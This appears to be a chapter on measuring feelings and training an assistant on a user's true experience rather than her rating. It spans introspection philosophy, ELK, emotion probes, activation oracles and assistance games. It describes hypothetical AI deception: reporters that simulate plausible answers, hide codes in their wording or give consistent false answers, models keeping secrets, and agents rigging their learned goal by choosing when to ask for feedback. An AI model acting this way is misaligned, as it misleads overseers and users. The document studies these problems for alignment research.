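In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang describes how scientists gradually got around this. They began by trusting touch, and they trusted an instrument somewhat because its reading generally rose in things that felt hotter. Later they used instruments to correct touch. If you hold one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then put both in lukewarm water, it feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. The water can't be both, and the thermometer gives a single reading.

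In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same kind with each other because he had no true temperature to check them against. Mercury thermometers made from different types of glass disagreed. Air thermometers agreed well even when they contained air at different densities, so he preferred them. Thermodynamics later defined temperature without relying on any particular substance, which helped scientists understand and correct the remaining errors.

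Pain researchers can copy some of this by preferring signatures that give consistent results across scanners and kinds of pain, and dropping those that don't. But they don't yet have a theory that explains what pain is and why a given pattern should track it, as thermodynamics does for temperature.

Physicists could disregard how the water felt to their hands because they were studying the water. Someone studying the feelings themselves has no reason to disregard either one, because the water really did feel cool to one hand and warm to the other.

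### Experiments without reports

*No-report experiments* address a narrower problem: a brain measure may pick up the act of reporting along with the experience. One common method uses binocular rivalry, in which each eye sees a different image and the person's experience switches between the two every few seconds. In a standard rivalry experiment, the person presses a button to report each switch.

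Stefan Frässle and colleagues (2014) detected switches in what people saw without having them press a button. They showed patterns moving in opposite directions and tracked people's eye movements, which tend to follow the pattern being seen. When people didn't have to press a button, much of the usual activity at the front of the brain disappeared. That activity seems to have had more to do with monitoring and reporting the switch than with seeing it.

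Pain and mood measures may be contaminated in the same way, because researchers usually train them on people who know they will have to give a rating. Testing the measures on people who don't expect to rate anything could help remove this contamination. But eye movements count as evidence of what people see only because they match button presses in other sessions, so even the method that uses them starts from reports. The philosopher Ned Block adds that someone who doesn't press a button may still notice the switch and think about it, and this thinking could show up in the scan.

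### Is there a fact beyond the report?

So far, we have assumed that there is a fact about how Alice's afternoon felt, and that the circle is a practical obstacle to finding it out. Some philosophers think this assumption is partly wrong, and a developer's choice of target depends on whether they are right.

Daniel Dennett's method for studying experience, *heterophenomenology*, treats what people say about it rather like a novel. The author decides what happens in the story, but readers needn't believe that it really happened. Researchers then try to explain why the person gives this account, using brain scans, reaction times or anything else that helps. Schwitzgebel points out that Dennett thinks we can come close to infallibility if others interpret us charitably, even though people often call him a pessimist about introspective reports.

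Dennett supports his view with a story about two coffee tasters who no longer enjoy their company's coffee. One believes it tastes the same to him but his standards have changed, while the other believes his standards are the same but the taste has changed. Dennett argues that neither man can tell by introspection whether he is right, and he doubts that there is always a further fact to be right about. Alice could be in the same position. If she rated her walks 8 last year and rates them 6 now, she may enjoy them less, or she may expect more from a walk.

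A critic can answer that some facts are hard to find. If tests showed that a taster's tongue had become less sensitive, this would support his claim that the taste had changed. Dennett accepts that physical evidence could help but doesn't think it must always settle the matter.

On Dennett's view, the developer should aim at what Alice would sincerely say if she had time to think and no reason to be polite. This target is harder to reach than the number in the app, since it excludes the 7 she gave to be polite. But the developer doesn't have to find a feeling that differs from everything Alice would sincerely judge, do or show.

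*Illusionists* such as Keith Frankish go further and hold that experience has no private, indescribable qualities, and only seems to have them because the brain misrepresents its own workings. They still accept that burns are terrible, since a burn grabs people's attention, distresses them and makes them desperate for the pain to stop.

Illusionists argue that if neuroscience could fully explain why people believe in these qualities without mentioning the qualities themselves, people would believe in them whether or not they existed, so the belief would be poor evidence for them. Many philosophers reply that this can't work for pain, because seeming to be in agony is being in agony. An illusionist can agree that the agony is real but say that people have a mistaken theory of what it consists of.

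A developer who accepted illusionism would target the reactions themselves, such as distress and the urge to make the pain stop. Researchers can measure these, at least in principle. But one reaction can change without another, as may happen when a placebo makes a burn less upsetting but no less intense, so the developer would have to decide which to reduce.

Ned Block argues that people experience more than they can report. He relies on an experiment by George Sperling, who flashed three rows of four letters for a fraction of a second. People felt that they had seen all twelve letters but could name only about four. In another version, a tone just after the letters vanished indicated which row to name. People could then name about three of the four letters in any row, which suggests that about nine of the twelve were still available. Block concludes that people had experienced nearly all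 the letters and that most faded before people could name them.

Critics reply that the brain may have stored the letters without the person experiencing them. On their account, people have a vague impression of a full grid, and the tone makes them experience the letters in one row. They add that if an experience had no effect on anything a person could say, do or think, no experiment could detect it. Block answers that scientists often accept things they can't observe directly because they are part of the best explanation, and that a theory of the brain could support unreported experience in the same way.

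If Block is right, even a perfectly honest diary leaves out some experiences, and a model can predict the diary without representing them. Asking Alice about particular parts of her day could recover some of them, as the tone did with the letters. But we would have no list of her feelings at lunch to check her answers against, as Sperling had for the letters he showed.

Schwitzgebel's position is closest to the everyday view. He thinks there are facts about experience and that people often get them wrong, for example about how much they see clearly.

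Schwitzgebel also points to mental images. Some people report images as vivid as ordinary sight, and others report none. Yet more than a century of research has found no consistent difference between these groups on tasks where images ought to help, such as rotating a shape in the mind. Schwitzgebel thinks many people misdescribe their images, though he admits that vividness might be useless for these tasks. A follower of Dennett could instead say that there was no precise fact about vividness for people to get wrong.

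On Schwitzgebel's view, the target for training is the experience itself. Ratings, facial expressions and brain scans are all fallible evidence about it, and when they conflict, none should automatically be trusted over the others.

### Questions with no single right answer

The answer to a question can be inaccessible because it is hard to find out, or because the question has no single right answer. More data could help only with the first problem.

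Schwitzgebel gives an example about belief, in which Ralph, a philosophy professor, sincerely argues that men and women are equally intelligent but is more surprised when a woman makes a clever remark. Schwitzgebel thinks it would not be quite right to say either that Ralph believes what he argues or that he doesn't. Whether Alice is happy in her job could also lack a yes-or-no answer. Suppose she tells friends she likes it and is absorbed for hours when a project goes well, but she sleeps badly on Sunday nights. Even someone who knew all of this and had a perfect record of her brain activity might find that neither "happy" nor "unhappy" described her well.

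A single number hides this, because Alice has to type one rating and the model has to predict it. It might be more honest for the model to describe the bad Sundays and the good projects separately and let her decide how much each one matters.

Some questions about feelings have clear answers even though others don't, just as some people are clearly bald even though no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. There may be no fact about whether Alice's Tuesday was a 6 or a 7, but if she spent Wednesday in agony with a burned hand, Tuesday felt better. The assistant can learn to rank Tuesday above Wednesday without anyone settling on an exact number for Tuesday.

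## Reading what a model has inferred about a person

A brain scan is expensive, and Alice has to lie still for it. The assistant is much easier to inspect, because the developer can record every number it computes while processing information about her day. If it predicts her ratings well, some of those numbers may already track how she feels, even on evenings when she types 7 to be polite. The developer could train the assistant to put this information into words or try to measure it directly from the numbers.

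### Penalties meant to favour honest answers

Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make training produce a direct translator rather than a human simulator. Penalties on complexity and computation can fail when the predictor is very large, and rewarding a reporter for stopping early can fail when a person's answer can be predicted earlier than the facts can.

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising a reporter that would work with many different predictors. A translator reads particular numbers inside one predictor, so it would produce gibberish if attached to another. A simulator needs only the predicted video, which many predictors could supply. But a simulator can avoid the penalty by checking that it is attached to the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers if it isn't. When the predictor is simple to describe, this check adds little complexity.

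A trainer could also compare answers across many situations. Suppose the logs for two parties are nearly identical, except that after the second one Alice tells her sister she was miserable. A simulator might report loneliness only for the second party, because no one could have found out about it after the first. A trainer who saw both answers might become suspicious. But a simulator can learn to predict these comparisons and give false answers that are consistent with each other. Christiano and colleagues think this is probably always possible, though they call their argument far from watertight. Even so, keeping false answers consistent across a huge number of comparisons could take more computation than answering honestly.

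### What the prize entries added

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited other people to propose solutions. Its *ELK prize results* reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 to 56 of them. The main prizes went to 32 proposals that survived every counterexample listed up to that point, and the center then described a new counterexample to each type of proposal.

Some entrants suggested rewarding a reporter when its answers vary even though the observations don't. Suppose the assistant predicts the same messages, photos and rating on two Fridays, but its internal numbers differ because Alice slept badly before one of them. A simulator gives the same answer for both, while a translator may not. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the internal numbers to pick randomly among answers a person would find believable. It earns the reward by answering "lonely"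 on some Fridays and "content" on others, without describing her mood.

Other proposals failed for different reasons:

| Proposal | Why it might favour a translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Reward answers that help a second AI system, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal numbers | True answers contain useful information | The reporter hides a code in its wording, or in answers that nobody can check |
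| Penalise answers that change abruptly when the predictor's state changes slightly | A simulator's answer flips as soon as a trick becomes too quick for the camera | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter uses it | Compression may discard what a simulator needs | The compressor can simulate the human itself and store the result |
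| Begin with a simple predictor and update the reporter as the predictor grows | Small updates may preserve honesty | The predictor may add an entirely new way of making predictions, for which simulation is easier to learn |

These counterexamples show that a method *could* fail, and some require rather unlucky assumptions. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that some method works even in the worst case at perhaps 50%.

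### Christiano's model with two heads

A separate proposal by Christiano is meant to cancel the simulator's advantage in simplicity. In his illustrative figures, the translator needs 10,000 bits and the simulator 1,000, on top of the N bits for their shared picture of the world. He imagines a model with two outputs, or *heads*, one that gives the true answer and one that predicts what a person would say.

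Training first sets both heads and half of the picture of the world, leaving out how people answer questions. It then fills in the rest, keeping only versions in which the two heads agree on questions that people answer correctly. The rules for honest translation already contain the meanings of words, so requiring agreement determines much of how the people in the model must talk. If this saves the full 10,000 bits, the total is

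(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

which equals the simulator's total.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, written by a collaborator of Christiano's, shows how a dishonest model could exploit the same procedure. Training enforces agreement between the heads without adding to the model's bit count. A dishonest model can replace agreement with a different condition, such as requiring one part of each record to predict the rest, which may save even more bits. One repair is to check agreement on every possible input, not just the training data, but only where the person in the model should understand the question. A model can then pass by representing people as understanding nothing, so that the check never applies. The post calls this problem basically fatal to the repaired version.

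Even if the procedure worked, it would only produce a tie. Christiano would break the tie by adding questions that people ordinarily get wrong but that a more careful investigation gets right. Investigators could check the answer to a question about blackmail by looking for the threatening letters, but to check one about Alice's party, they would mostly have to ask her again.

### How a probe works

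A developer can also try to measure what the assistant represents without changing it. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small formula that uses these numbers to estimate something, such as whether the text describes a sad person. The simplest kind is a weighted sum, like the brain measure of pain.

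To build one, the researcher chooses a layer and some tokens, collects texts with labels, and fits the weights. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each emotion. The researchers took activations from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and averaged them over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion, they then averaged over its stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. They also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral text.

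If a model had only two activations, and they averaged (5, 2) over happy stories and (3, 3) over all stories, the weights for "happy" would be the difference, (2, −1). A new text with activations of (6, 1) would score 2 × 6 − 1 × 1 = 11, and one with (2, 4) would score 0.

A probe trained on stories might have learned only the vocabulary of sad ones, so Sofroniew and colleagues tested it on messages that imply an emotion without naming it. A message about a dog that had died that morning raised the "sad" score. They also changed the strength of emotion vectors inside the model, which is called *steering*. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed a possible activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding "hostile" made it less likely. Steering shows that the information affects the output, whereas a probe alone might detect something that doesn't.

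One of their tests shows how easily a developer could misread a probe. A user writes that they feel really great because they have taken some Tylenol and their pain is gone. When the dose in the message increases from 1,000 mg to a dangerous 8,000 mg, the "terrified" score rises in the later layers, even though the user is cheerful. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the score as reflecting the model's assessment of the situation, and a developer would be wrong to read it as the user's fear.

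### Whose emotion does the probe measure?

Alice's assistant also writes text with its own emotional tone. If she writes that she lost her job, the activations may reflect her distress, the warmth of the reply the model is about to write, or both. Sofroniew and colleagues compared the scores at the end of a user's message with those just before the assistant's reply, using messages where the user's emotion and the assistant's should differ. The correlation was only 0.11. The "loving" score always rose before the reply, whatever the user had expressed.

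To separate the two speakers' emotions, the researchers had a model write dialogues in which each speaker had a randomly chosen emotion. They found one set of directions in the activations for the current speaker's emotion and a nearly unrelated set for the other person's. The directions weren't tied to the user or the assistant, since they stayed much the same when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the usual names.

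A developer interested in Alice should therefore use the speaker's directions on her messages and the other person's directions on the assistant's replies. The second reading is less specific to her, because those directions also seem to contain some of how the assistant might react to her mood. In both cases, the representation is mostly local. It tracks the emotion relevant to the next few words rather than anyone's state over time. A reading for sadness, for example, could be high on a sentence about a funeral and low on the next one about parking.

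Models also represent more lasting facts about users. Sofroniew and colleagues cite other researchers who extracted a user's age, gender and socioeconomic status from activations and found structured representations of users' emotional states. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained decoders to extract what a model has inferred about its user. They report that the decoders do better than asking the model directly, work in new contexts, and predict how the model will behave when someone edits the representation. They are partly concerned that such inferences can do harm. For example, a model might infer that a user is paranoid and then reinforce the user's unfounded fears. An inference can therefore affect the assistant's behavior whether or not it is true of the user.

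### From truth probes to activation oracles

Early work on reading out latent knowledge looked for truth in general. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced *contrast-consistent search*, which looks, without using labels, for a direction in a model's activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. Researchers later showed that other features can meet this condition, including the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. In separate work, researchers trained "quirky" models to give wrong answers whenever a certain name appeared, and probes could often still recover the right answer. In those experiments, somebody knew the right answer and could check the results against it.

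More recent methods train a language model to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert activations from one model into a copy of it, at positions where words would normally go, and ask the copy a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained the copy, called an activation oracle, on about a million examples. These included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about texts, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activations.

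They then tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one task, each model gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another task, models followed hidden instructions without revealing them, and the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52% for the best earlier method.

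A test with invented people is closer to Alice's case. The researchers trained models on the biographies of 100 fictional people, including each one's favourite food and sport. They then gave the model only a name and asked the oracle about that person. Oracles for the open models answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models themselves answered over 80% correctly when asked directly. So a fact may be hard to read from a model's activations even when the model can readily state it. The oracle can still be useful, since people want it mainly for information a model won't give when asked.

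Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracles often guess wrong and answer even when their confidence is low. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to fix this by improving the training questions, using activations from more layers and inserting the activations more strongly. On their own set of tests, where 0 is chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The answers became less vague and contained fewer invented details, but the researchers say the oracles still often invent them.

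Asking several times helps. On a secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten attempts agreed, the shared answer was right 94.3% of the time, but about four fifths of the cases didn't reach that level of agreement and had to be discarded. Agreement might help less with Alice's mood, because a model that relies on a common assumption, such as that people who smile are happy, could be wrong all ten times.

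Bauer and colleagues also found that extra training on narrow tasks never beat a simple linear probe. A developer with one fixed question, such as whether Alice is lonely, may therefore gain little from an oracle.

A more basic problem is *text inversion*, in which an oracle reconstructs the original words from the activations and answers as any reader would. Given the activations for "Lovely evening!", it could recover the message and report that Alice had a lovely evening. The developer would learn only what Alice's friends could learn from reading the message, though the answer would seem to show what the model had inferred about her.

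A newer method avoids labels written by people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses two models, one to turn an activation into text and one to turn the text back into an activation. According to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, and the texts become more informative during training. Labellers' mistakes therefore can't enter at this stage. But the method closely resembles the prize proposal that rewards answers for helping a second system reconstruct the predictor's internal numbers, so the same counterexample applies in principle. The text could carry information in its wording rather than in its ordinary meaning.

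### A probe fitted to ratings may find the predicted rating

Suppose the assistant represents both Alice's feeling and the number she is about to type, and the developer fits a probe using her ratings as labels. Here are two evenings:

| | Inferred feeling | Predicted rating | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet Tuesday | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Friday's party | 3 | 8 | 8 |

A probe that outputs the predicted rating has no error. A probe that outputs the inferred feeling has no error on Tuesday but a squared error of (8 − 3)² = 25 on Friday, so fitting the probe favours the predicted rating. If the developer uses only evenings like Tuesday, both probes fit perfectly and the developer can't use the labels to tell them apart.

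This is the same problem as with the trained reporter, on a smaller scale. A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person by itself, but it doesn't need to if the assistant has already predicted what Alice will say.

### Using stories to tell them apart

In fiction, the author decides what a character feels. If the story states that Nora was miserable at the wedding, she was miserable, and nobody has to rely on what she told the other guests. The developer can therefore write stories in which feeling and statement vary separately:

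| Nora felt | Nora said she felt | Probe that follows the feeling | Probe that follows the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | Happy | Happy | Happy |
| Happy | Unhappy | Happy | Unhappy |
| Unhappy | Happy | Unhappy | Happy |
| Unhappy | Unhappy | Unhappy | Unhappy |

The developer fits the probe on the first and last kinds of story, where feelings and statements agree, and tests it on the middle two, where they differ. Out of 200 test stories, a probe that follows feelings gets all 200 right and one that follows statements gets none. A score of about 100 could mean that the probe mixes the two or that it has learned something unrelated, so the developer would need to run more tests.

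The feeling should come before the statement in half of the stories. Otherwise, a probe that tracks whichever emotion came last could look like one that tracks feelings or statements. Some stories should also include another character with a different mood. The developer should read the activations at several points, since a local representation may match Nora's cheerful sentence while she is speaking and return to her misery afterwards.

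If the probe tracks what characters say they feel rather than what they feel, the developer can refit it on all four kinds of story, using the characters' actual feelings as labels. The test stories then need new topics and new ways of hiding feelings, so that the probe can't succeed by matching plots from its training stories.

Sofroniew and colleagues have done something close to this second version. They created dialogues that began by describing a character's emotion, which the character then expressed, hid or had no occasion to mention. They fitted a probe to all of these to classify the emotion as one of 15, so guessing would be right 6.7% of the time. On new dialogues, the probe was right 71% of the time when the character openly expressed the emotion, 76% when the character hid it, and 39% when the characters were discussing a neutral topic.

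Those results show that a probe can detect the emotion assigned to a character even when the character displays a different one. But when the researchers ran the probe on a large collection of ordinary documents, its scores were very low, and the highest-scoring passages had little obvious emotional content. The researchers suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the training dialogues, and they think any lasting record of a character's mood may be in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

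### Why success with stories might not carry over to Alice

The clearest difference is that a story can state the feeling outright. A probe might pass by finding the sentence "Nora was miserable", but no narrator adds such a sentence to Alice's messages. The developer could delete the sentence before the model sees the story and leave only hints, such as Nora spending a long time in the bathroom. The probe would then have to infer the feeling, as it does for Alice. But the hints would come from an author's ideas about how hidden misery shows, and real misery may show in other ways or not at all. If the model wrote the stories, as in the work on Sonnet 4.5, the test checks the probe against the model's own idea of misery.

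Stories also contain only the errors in people's reports that somebody thought to include, so they leave out any that no one has noticed. An author can write about a man who is angry over the dishes and sincerely denies it, or a patient who remembers a long procedure as mild because it ended gently, and the developer should include such characters.

The Alignment Research Center raises a similar objection to training reporters in simulations where the right answers are known. A reporter may translate honestly in the simulation and still do something else in the real world. The model could treat a narrator's description as settling what a character feels, but handle a user like Alice quite differently, for example by forecasting her next message. A probe fitted to how the model represents characters' feelings might miss what it uses for Alice, or find nothing because the model doesn't represent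 her mood at all.

A probe might still improve on the nightly rating. A language model learns from novels, diaries, and posts by people explaining that they said they were fine when they weren't. These are reports too, but many of their writers had less reason to be polite than Alice has when she gives her rating. A model might learn from them that someone who praises a party and then avoids the host for two days has often had a bad time. A probe that detected this inference would give the developer a useful second estimate of how Alice felt on Friday.

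The probe's reading would be a second estimate from a model that can be wrong about Alice. Even a perfect probe reveals only what the model has inferred, and the story test can't measure how accurate those inferences are for real people. Suppose the probe reads "lonely", but Alice types 8 and tells her sister in confidence that she had a lovely time. The model may have detected something that Alice missed or kept to herself, or it may have applied a pattern that fits most people who avoid a host, when Alice was only busy.

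## Objectives that treat a report as evidence

The developer can treat Alice's 8 as evidence of her experience, without either taking it at face value or ignoring it. A doctor who knows that a patient plays down pain will take "it's a bit sore" seriously. An assistant could read ratings in the same way if its objective were Alice's experience rather than her rating. In R = E + D, R is the rating, E is the experience, and D is everything else that affects her answer. The developer stops rewarding R and tries to reward E. How well this works depends on how much the developer knows about D.

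### A game with a hidden goal

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. Both get the same reward, which depends on a quantity, θ, that represents what the person values. Only the person knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it observes what the person does. Researchers also call such games assistance games.

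In one example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.51 and only her own items count, she does best by making two paperclips, worth 1.02. But if the robot starts out treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, it can infer from two paperclips only that θ is above 0.5. It would then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's, so she does better by showing the robot how weak her preference is.

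For Alice, θ could stand for how different plans make her feel. The assistant is not rewarded for the 8 itself. If it pressures her into typing 8 however the evening goes, an 8 is just as likely after a bad evening as after a good one, so an assistant that updates its beliefs correctly learns nothing from it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) argues on similar grounds that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive.

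The game assumes that Alice knows θ, though people can be wrong about how they feel. It also gives her a reason to answer honestly, since a truthful 3 tonight should lead to better evenings later. But she may type 7 out of politeness without thinking about what the assistant will learn from it.

### How much an 8 reveals

Suppose the assistant has to work out whether evening walks make Alice feel better or worse, and starts at 50% for each. If walks make her feel better, she types 8 after 40% of them. If they make her feel worse, she still types 8 after 30%, because a low number seems ungrateful. After one 8, Bayes' rule gives

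P(better) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.57

A model that ignores her politeness might put the second figure at 5%, which gives a very different answer:

| Model of how Alice reports | Chance of an 8 if walks make her feel better | Chance of an 8 if they make her feel worse | P(better) after one 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 40% | 30% | 57% |
| Ignores politeness | 40% | 5% | 89% |

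Suppose another walk raises E by 2 points if walks make her feel better and lowers it by 3 if they don't. A walk is then worth suggesting only if P(better) is above 60%. The assistant with the accurate model doesn't suggest a walk, while the other calculates an expected gain of 1.4 points and suggests one.

More ratings can make the second assistant's estimate worse. Suppose walks do make Alice feel worse, and she types 8 after 30 of the next 100 walks. If both assistants start again from 50%, P(better) falls to about 10% under the accurate model. The second assistant's model predicts about 40 eights if walks make her feel better and five if they don't, so its P(better) rises to almost 100%.

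The assistant could also ask another question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to language-model agents that must decide whether a question is worth asking. After Alice gives one rating of 8, learning for certain how walks affect her would gain about 1.1 points on average, because there is a 57% chance of gaining 2. A second rating given with the same politeness would gain only 0.07. Making it easy for Alice to complain would therefore help much more than asking her again.

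Treating reports as evidence removes the parts of D that the reporting model describes correctly, such as a known habit of politeness. It leaves any part that the model omits or gets wrong.

### Where does the reporting model come from?

The figures of 40% and 30% have to come from somewhere, and Alice's ratings can't supply them. Suppose she enjoys some walks and not others, and types 8 after 30% of them. If she reports frankly, as in the second row of the table, she enjoyed about 71% of her walks:

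0.71 × 40% + 0.29 × 5% ≈ 30%

If she is polite, as in the first row, she enjoyed none of them. Another thousand ratings with the same share of eights would fit both explanations equally well.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a more general result by splitting a person into a reward function, which describes what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns her wants into actions. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the planner could produce that behaviour whatever she wants. Alice, for example, might type the same numbers however she felt.

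Scientists often deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program, and argue that absurd explanations like this one are simpler than the sensible one. They also argue that it is about as simple to suppose that a person wants the exact opposite and reliably chooses badly. The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language. But it applies even if the observer knows everything about how the person behaves, so adding Alice's cancelled plans and late nights to her ratings wouldn't resolve the ambiguity.

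The developer needs an assumption from outside the data, for example that people usually avoid what makes them miserable. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree. The assumption may well be right, but the developer can't confirm it from Alice's ratings.

### How wrong can the reporting model be?

No model of Alice will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause small errors in what the assistant infers. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach two conclusions. A tiny error can cause a huge mistake about θ, but their example requires the person's behaviour to depart from the model at exactly the actions in the data. Under a milder assumption,

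expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × (gap between real and assumed behaviour)

where c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on θ. Improving the model then tightens the limit on the error. The assumption is roughly that as θ moves steadily in one direction, an action that has become less likely doesn't become more likely again. Alice could break it if she types 8 less often as her evenings get worse, but more often on the very worst ones because she doesn't want to talk about them.

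Even if the assumption holds, the developer can't calculate the gap without knowing how Alice reports each feeling. Hong and colleagues tested their result on tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft, where researchers can know the goal.

Other experiments show that some errors matter much more than others. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) simulates people who are still learning which options are good for them. An assistant that ignored this learning did worse than no assistant in almost every case. But an assistant that used one fairly crude model of learning helped all the simulated people who learned imperfectly. Separately, Lang and colleagues gave a learner the correct model of what a simulated person believed about events she couldn't see. In three of four cases, the learner found the best behaviour and ordinary training didn't. They warn that this method needs a complete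 model of the person's beliefs, and that even then the feedback can have more than one interpretation.

The most impressive result comes from a task with a clear goal. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help players build houses in Minecraft without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses the player wanted. A simulated player working alone completed 71% of the house with 200 building actions. Together, the player and assistant completed 80%, with the player taking 158 actions. Real players also needed fewer actions with the assistant than alone, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

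The assistant relied on a model of how people build when they have a particular house in mind. Researchers can fit such a model because a house is a grid of blocks they can record. To do the same for Alice, they would need a record of her feelings as well as her ratings. Survey researchers can use grey circles to calibrate how people use a scale because they know how dark the circles are, but they don't know in advance how an evening feels to someone.

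Language models may make assistance games more practical without solving this problem. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that infers a person's goals from conversation and revises them as she changes her mind. The method uses language models to simulate users with different goals and to judge which goals are likely. If the simulated users are franker than Alice, the assistant will mistake her politeness for enjoyment.

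### Steering what the system learns

A developer might train the assistant to maximise the reporting model's estimate of E. But the estimate is then another score that the assistant can raise by controlling what the reporting model learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem in systems that learn a goal while already pursuing it.

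The main example is a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Alice's assistant could do something similar by choosing whether to ask her after a good dinner or at eleven at night.

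In a simulation, both parents would have said "doctor" if asked, but the agent gave each goal half weight until it asked. It therefore never asked and went straight for the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own calculation but −0.1 on the correct goal, where it could have scored 0.9. If Alice's assistant counts an unrated evening as average, it has the same reason not to ask for a rating after a bad evening.

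Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions meant to prevent this. A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent's actions cannot change, on average, the goal it will learn. An unriggable process still allows some manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards. Each reward still has a 50% chance, so the process is unriggable, but the agent is now rewarded for losing, which is much easier.

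The stronger condition is that the learning process is *uninfluenceable*, meaning that the goal depends only on facts the agent can't change, so the agent can only discover it. An assistance game meets this condition if θ is fixed and the assistant updates correctly. Armstrong and colleagues show how to make other learning processes uninfluenceable, using the example of a reward written in an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that *will be* in the envelope in an hour can write a high one itself. If it is instead told to maximise the reward that *would have been* there if nobody had switched it on, writing in the envelope gains it nothing.

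The developer could use the ratings Alice would have given without the assistant, perhaps estimated from a diary she kept before installing it. The assistant can't change that diary by pleading for an 8 or showing her a flattering photo. This removes the part of D that the assistant causes, but not the parts caused by Alice's politeness, faulty memory and way of using the scale, because those affected the diary too.

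It also makes mistakes hard to correct. Armstrong and colleagues say a learning process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. If Alice later explains that she was just being polite in the diary, the assistant can use her explanation only if the developer planned for it.

### Counting only the effects that pass through experience

An old diary goes out of date, so the developer may still want to use tonight's rating. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) suggest using a *path-specific objective*, which ignores any effect an action has through a *delicate* part of the world. A part of the world is delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate.

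In one example, a robot gets 10 points for reaching an ice cream by a short path, or 1 point for taking a long path on which the ice cream melts. A person blocks the short path, and an ordinary robot pushes the person into a river. If the robot's objective treats the person's position as delicate, the robot calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing the person then gains it nothing, so it takes the long path.

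For Alice, the delicate part is the reporting process. The assistant calculates her rating with the E that its plan would produce but the D she would have had if it had done nothing:

| Plan | E | D | Rating | Rating with D held at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 6 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| A dull outing, then a photo of its best moment | 6.5 | 3 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| A call with her sister | 8 | 1 | 9 | 9 |

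An assistant that maximises the rating picks the outing, and one with the path-specific objective picks the call.

Nobody observes the last figure for the outing, which is the rating Alice would give if the outing had happened but the photo hadn't affected her answer. To estimate it, the developer needs a causal diagram, a default action to compare with, and a prediction of D under that default.

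An experiment can supply some of this. Once the outing is over, the developer could toss a coin to decide whether Alice sees the photo before she rates the outing. The photo can't change how the outing felt, so any average difference between the ratings comes from D. But a gloomy forecast in the morning could change both how her day feels and the standard she judges it by, and comparing ratings can't separate these effects. Farquhar and colleagues note that path-specific effects lasting more than one step generally can't be identified from experiments without further assumptions, and that psychological states are hard to observe.

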